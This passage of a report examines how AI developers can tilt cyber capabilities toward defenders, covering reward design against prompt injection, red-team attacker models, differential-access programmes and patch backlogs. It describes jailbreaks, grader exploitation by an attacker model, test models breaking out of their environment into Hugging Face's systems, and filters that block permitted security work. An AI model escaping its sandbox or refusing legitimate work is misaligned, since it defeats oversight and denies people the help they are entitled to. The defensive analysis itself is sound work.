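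The models had some advantages. The institute switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly, the network had no active defenders, so nobody was looking for signs of an intruder or shutting down compromised machines. The test therefore measures attack skill but not the balance between attack and defence. To measure that balance, the institute could have a second copy of the same model protect the network, and count both the intrusions it stops and the hours the company can still operate.

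## How developers can direct the gains to defenders

The skill that lets a model break into a network can also help the network's owner find the weak points first. Which use wins out depends partly on the developer, who decides what training rewards, who can run the attacker and who gets a new model first. The evidence for these choices ranges from controlled experiments to plain argument:

| Choice | Evidence that it helps defenders |
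|---|---|
| Reward finished work as well as resistance | Part of several methods that worked in experiments |
| Pay more for a correct repair than for a discovery | Contest results and arguments |
| Spend more computing on checking repairs | Experiments on the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws |
| Give the attacker and defender separate weights | Small experiments, with a clear gain for the defender only in the smallest model |
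| Train the attacker against several defenders | OpenAI's experiments, which measured the attacker |
| Hold out the strongest attacks for evaluation | Improves the test rather than the defender |
| Keep the attacker private | Argument |
| Train the defender on what the attacker finds | Controlled experiments |
| Give defenders access first | Counts of flaws found and repaired, with no comparison group |

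### Rewarding finished work

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks does best by refusing everything. Also rewarding it for finishing tasks removes that incentive, but the developer then has to decide how much worse a successful attack is than an unfinished task.

CoER, the method for training agents against prompt injection, gives the agent 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 for falling for the attack. Suppose the agent can't tell whether a web page is malicious. It can stop, or it can carry on and finish the task unless an attack succeeds, which happens with probability $q$. If falling for the attack costs $L$, carrying on is better when

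$$(1-q) - Lq > -0.2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{1.2}{1+L}$$

With CoER's penalty of 1, the agent should continue unless the risk is above 60%. The developer would have to raise the penalty to 11 to make it stop at a 10% risk, and to 119 to make it stop at a 1% risk. An agent that sorts newsletters can tolerate more risk than one that sends bank transfers, so no single penalty suits both. If the penalty is very large, the agent may learn to stop at anything unfamiliar before it learns to recognise attacks.

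CoER combined this reward with co-training and supervised examples, so its results don't show how much the reward itself contributed.

OpenAI used a similar reward when it trained defenders against GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues built most of their attack scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, so the defender practised resisting attacks while doing normal work. When the attacker replaced an image, such as a scanned financial document, the new image had to keep the facts the defender needed. Otherwise the attacker could have made the task impossible, and the defender would have lost reward for a failure it couldn't prevent.

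The main difficulty is checking the defender's responses. A program or another model has to judge both whether the attack failed and whether the defender did its task correctly, and attackers learn to exploit its mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the rules banned pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic checker counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick. A defender trained on enough cases like this one might become reluctant to write Chinese without becoming any safer.

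### Paying for repair

The developer of a model that looks for software flaws also has to choose how much to reward it for finding them and how much for repairing them. The AI Cyber Challenge gave three times as many points for a patch as for a proof of vulnerability. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers based the points on how much of a software developer's time each submission would save or waste.

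An invented example shows how the points affect where a system should spend its effort. Suppose it has 150 hours and will never run out of flaws to find. Proving a flaw takes 2 hours. A quick patch takes 1 more hour and is right half the time, while a carefully checked patch takes 3 more hours and is right 90% of the time. The system can choose among three strategies:

| Strategy | Time spent on repair | Proofs | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
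|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find only | 0% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Find, then patch quickly | 33% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Find, then patch and check | 60% | 30 | 27 | 3 |

The next table shows the total score for each strategy under four sets of points, with the best score in bold:

| Proof | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Find only | Patch quickly | Patch and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | **450** | 350 | 234 |
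| 2 | 6 | 0 | 150 | **250** | 222 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 150 | 200 | **216** |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 150 | **162** |

If proving that a flaw exists earns more points than patching one, the system scores highest by spending all its time finding flaws, which leaves 75 known flaws unrepaired. If the two values are swapped, it scores highest by spending a third of its time on repair, but it does so with quick patches, half of which are wrong. Subtracting 2 points for each wrong patch makes careful checking worthwhile. Without a penalty, a correct patch would have to earn more than ten times as much as a proof to have the same effect.

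With quick patching, 75 of the system's 100 submissions are correct, so the AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy factor would take away only 1 of the system's 250 points. A developer who copied the contest's points and accuracy factor might therefore get a system that repairs more but checks too little.

Giving no reward for proofs, as in the last row, would be risky in training. A model that rarely writes a correct patch would get almost no reward, so it would have little to learn from. Proofs also help the system test its patches. Giving some reward for a proof and penalizing wrong patches avoids both problems.

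Contest teams responded to scoring rules. Three of the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists decided not to submit patches without proofs, because those patches carried a higher risk of a penalty. But no team used the contest's points as a training reward. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, rewarding each with a different point system, then compare how many new flaws each can find and correctly repair.

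The penalty works only if someone can tell which patches are wrong, and automatic tests miss many of them. Fuzzing the repaired program and comparing several candidate patches can catch some of these, and both cost much less than expert review. But they can miss a change to the program's normal behaviour, so a person will need to review the most important repairs.

### Shaping the attacker

Giving the attacker and defender separate weights requires training a second model, and in small experiments it seemed to help the attacker more than the defender. The better reason to do it is practical. As Paulus and colleagues point out, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

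Training the attacker against several defenders, as OpenAI did to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied, takes more computation. It also makes the attacker better at adapting to models it was not trained against, including those of other companies. Defenders benefit only if they then train on the attacks it finds.

The developer also has to keep the attacker controllable. Wallace and colleagues mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's training so that it would stay honest and keep following instructions. They found that a few examples or some general guidance were enough to steer it towards particular kinds of attack. A red team can therefore direct it at the attacks a new product most needs to withstand, but someone who stole the model could steer it just as easily.

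Holding the strongest attacks out of training, as OpenAI did for one test of GPT-5.6, has a more obvious drawback, because the defender could learn most from them. A developer can recover much of the loss by training the next model on the held-out attacks and collecting new ones for the next test. But all the attacks still come from the same attacker, so the test can miss weaknesses that a new attacker would find.

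### Keeping the attacker private

OpenAI says in its post announcing GPT-Red that it keeps the model for internal use, which keeps the model's malicious skills away from adversaries. But others can build something similar. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a small attacker directly against two of the GPT-5.6 models, and it often beat them. Secrecy therefore delays adversaries, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly outsiders can train their own attackers.

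A private model can also do damage without being stolen. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and which it later deactivated and encrypted. A developer that keeps a strong attacker therefore has to control what the model can reach while it runs, as well as who can copy its weights.

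A developer can use a private attacker to protect users by training the defender on the attacker's findings. This worked in OpenAI's controlled experiments. If the developer runs the defender on its own computers, it can deliver the improvement to every user at once. Software companies usually can't do this because each customer has to install the patch, and neither can a developer that has released its model's weights.

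### When the released model can attack

Keeping separate weights for the attacker and defender helps less when the model a developer sells can already attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that the newest Gemini model was a much better attacker than older ones, although Google hadn't trained any of them specifically to attack. Attack skill can therefore rise with general ability, even without training for it.

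Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the abilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. To address this, the company releases one model with two sets of safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how this worked in June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for approved users, was the same model without some of those restrictions.

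The public version still has the attack skill, and only filters keep users from it. As an example of what the filters must block, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Filters can fail, as the UK AI Security Institute showed when it developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. They can also hinder defenders. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, and the company is still trying to make them block ordinary secure programming less often.

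Adversarial training might add to the problem if a model trained on thousands of attacks also learns to write them. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 became better at resisting prompt injections, but not whether it became better at writing them. OpenAI could check by training one version of the model with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, then comparing how well they attack the same unfamiliar targets.

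### The 2025 proposals for differential access

A developer that can't separate attack skill from defence skill can still decide who gets to use them. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls this differential access, which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes different rules for different levels of risk. For lower-risk abilities, it recommends open access and active promotion, so that important defenders adopt them quickly. For medium-risk abilities, it recommends controlled distribution that gives certain defenders priority. Sorting abilities by risk makes sense because so many of them help both attackers and defenders. But the risk of releasing an ability changes over time. Once attackers can get it elsewhere, withholding it from ordinary defenders does more harm than good.

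Early access helps defenders only if they use the time to repair flaws. In the earlier model of a program with 100 flaws, suppose each side's tools find 90% of them. If the defender does nothing, the attacker can use 90 flaws on average. If the defender searches first but repairs only 12% of the flaws that both sides find, the attacker can still use about 80. If the defender repairs 90% of them, the number falls to about 17.

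### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security researchers, companies and government partners models with fewer restrictions. In May 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a specialised version of GPT-5.5 through the programme (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Participants still may not create malware, extract data or test systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

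Before that, OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The company plans to strengthen the safeguards as its models improve. Hugging Face joined the programme after the July break-in, so its access came too late to help.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic started with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Google took part as a defender. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* lists it with Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among 12 large technology companies that were launch partners.

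A second programme covers security work more broadly. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
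| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must verify their identity or their business. Organisations in the top two tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. These rules matter because an attacker who took over an approved account would get the same access as its owner. Anthropic also keeps records of what participants do, with some exemptions, to look for misuse. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline.

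The rules also hinder defenders. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for client work, and Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work. Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

### What early access has achieved

The best results so far are in finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and several reported finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Some of this work led to repairs. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws found in Firefox, and the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic doesn't give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had fixed.

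Figures for open-source software are more detailed, because Anthropic publishes a running count. On 2 November 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't follow a strict sequence. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Removing duplicates lowered several of the November totals, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

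Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Outside firms found that 94% of the possible flaws they checked were real, but maintainers had patched only 12% of those reported to them. Users are also protected only after they install a patch, which the 12% figure doesn't measure.

The backlog creates another risk, because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Anthropic and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. Anthropic's public record shows only a coded fingerprint for each of these, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company had already found it. The full list needs at least as much protection as the model that produced it.

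In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the low number of patches and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for others to judge its results. Anthropic had explained in May that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, that its count missed some patches, and that many maintainers were overloaded. By November, the 90-day explanation could apply only to reports sent since early August.

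The third explanation looks more lasting. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Companies that repair their own code have less of this problem. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs, customers used the model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's entire count. These flaws may have been less serious, and nobody published a comparable check of the repairs. But Opus 4.7 was publicly available and weaker than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated flaws, so having people ready to make repairs may matter more than having the best model.

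### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their lead once attackers can use a model that is about as good. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, a few weeks after Glasswing began, and The Decoder reported that it matched Mythos in tests of cyber attacks. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so attackers didn't immediately gain everything that Glasswing's partners had. But no company can control how soon a rival produces a similar model or how well the rival protects it.

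A few weeks is short compared with the time repairs take. Anthropic estimated in May that patching a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. So even a flaw reported on the first day could still be open on many machines when a comparable model appeared. A longer head start would help, and so would faster repair, which doesn't depend on what other AI companies do.

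### Who gets left out

Early access tends to go to large organisations, because they are easy to vet and have staff who can act on the results. This can still protect smaller organisations, since everyone who uses Microsoft's or Amazon's software or cloud services may benefit when the company repairs a flaw. IAPS acknowledges this, but notes that US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed to be less involved in early access. It argues that the government should run its own programmes, partly because it has classified information about threats that AI companies can't see.

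Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a related concern about the power of AI companies. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models, and AI companies help decide who gets it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues for giving every defender broad access instead. That would help small organisations most, but once models are risky enough it would also help attackers, who can pose as defenders if nobody checks who they are.

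Wider access alone may not be enough, because a hospital with no security staff can't do much with a list of flaws. Members of the team behind the 2025 proposals argued in Lawfare that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends engineers to work with operators of critical infrastructure, and began offering open-source projects free, regular scans. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

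The engineers could help where staff are scarce, but more scans could add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic plans to propose patches as well as report flaws, which should save maintainers some work. Maintainers will still have to check each patch, and many already have more reports than they can handle.
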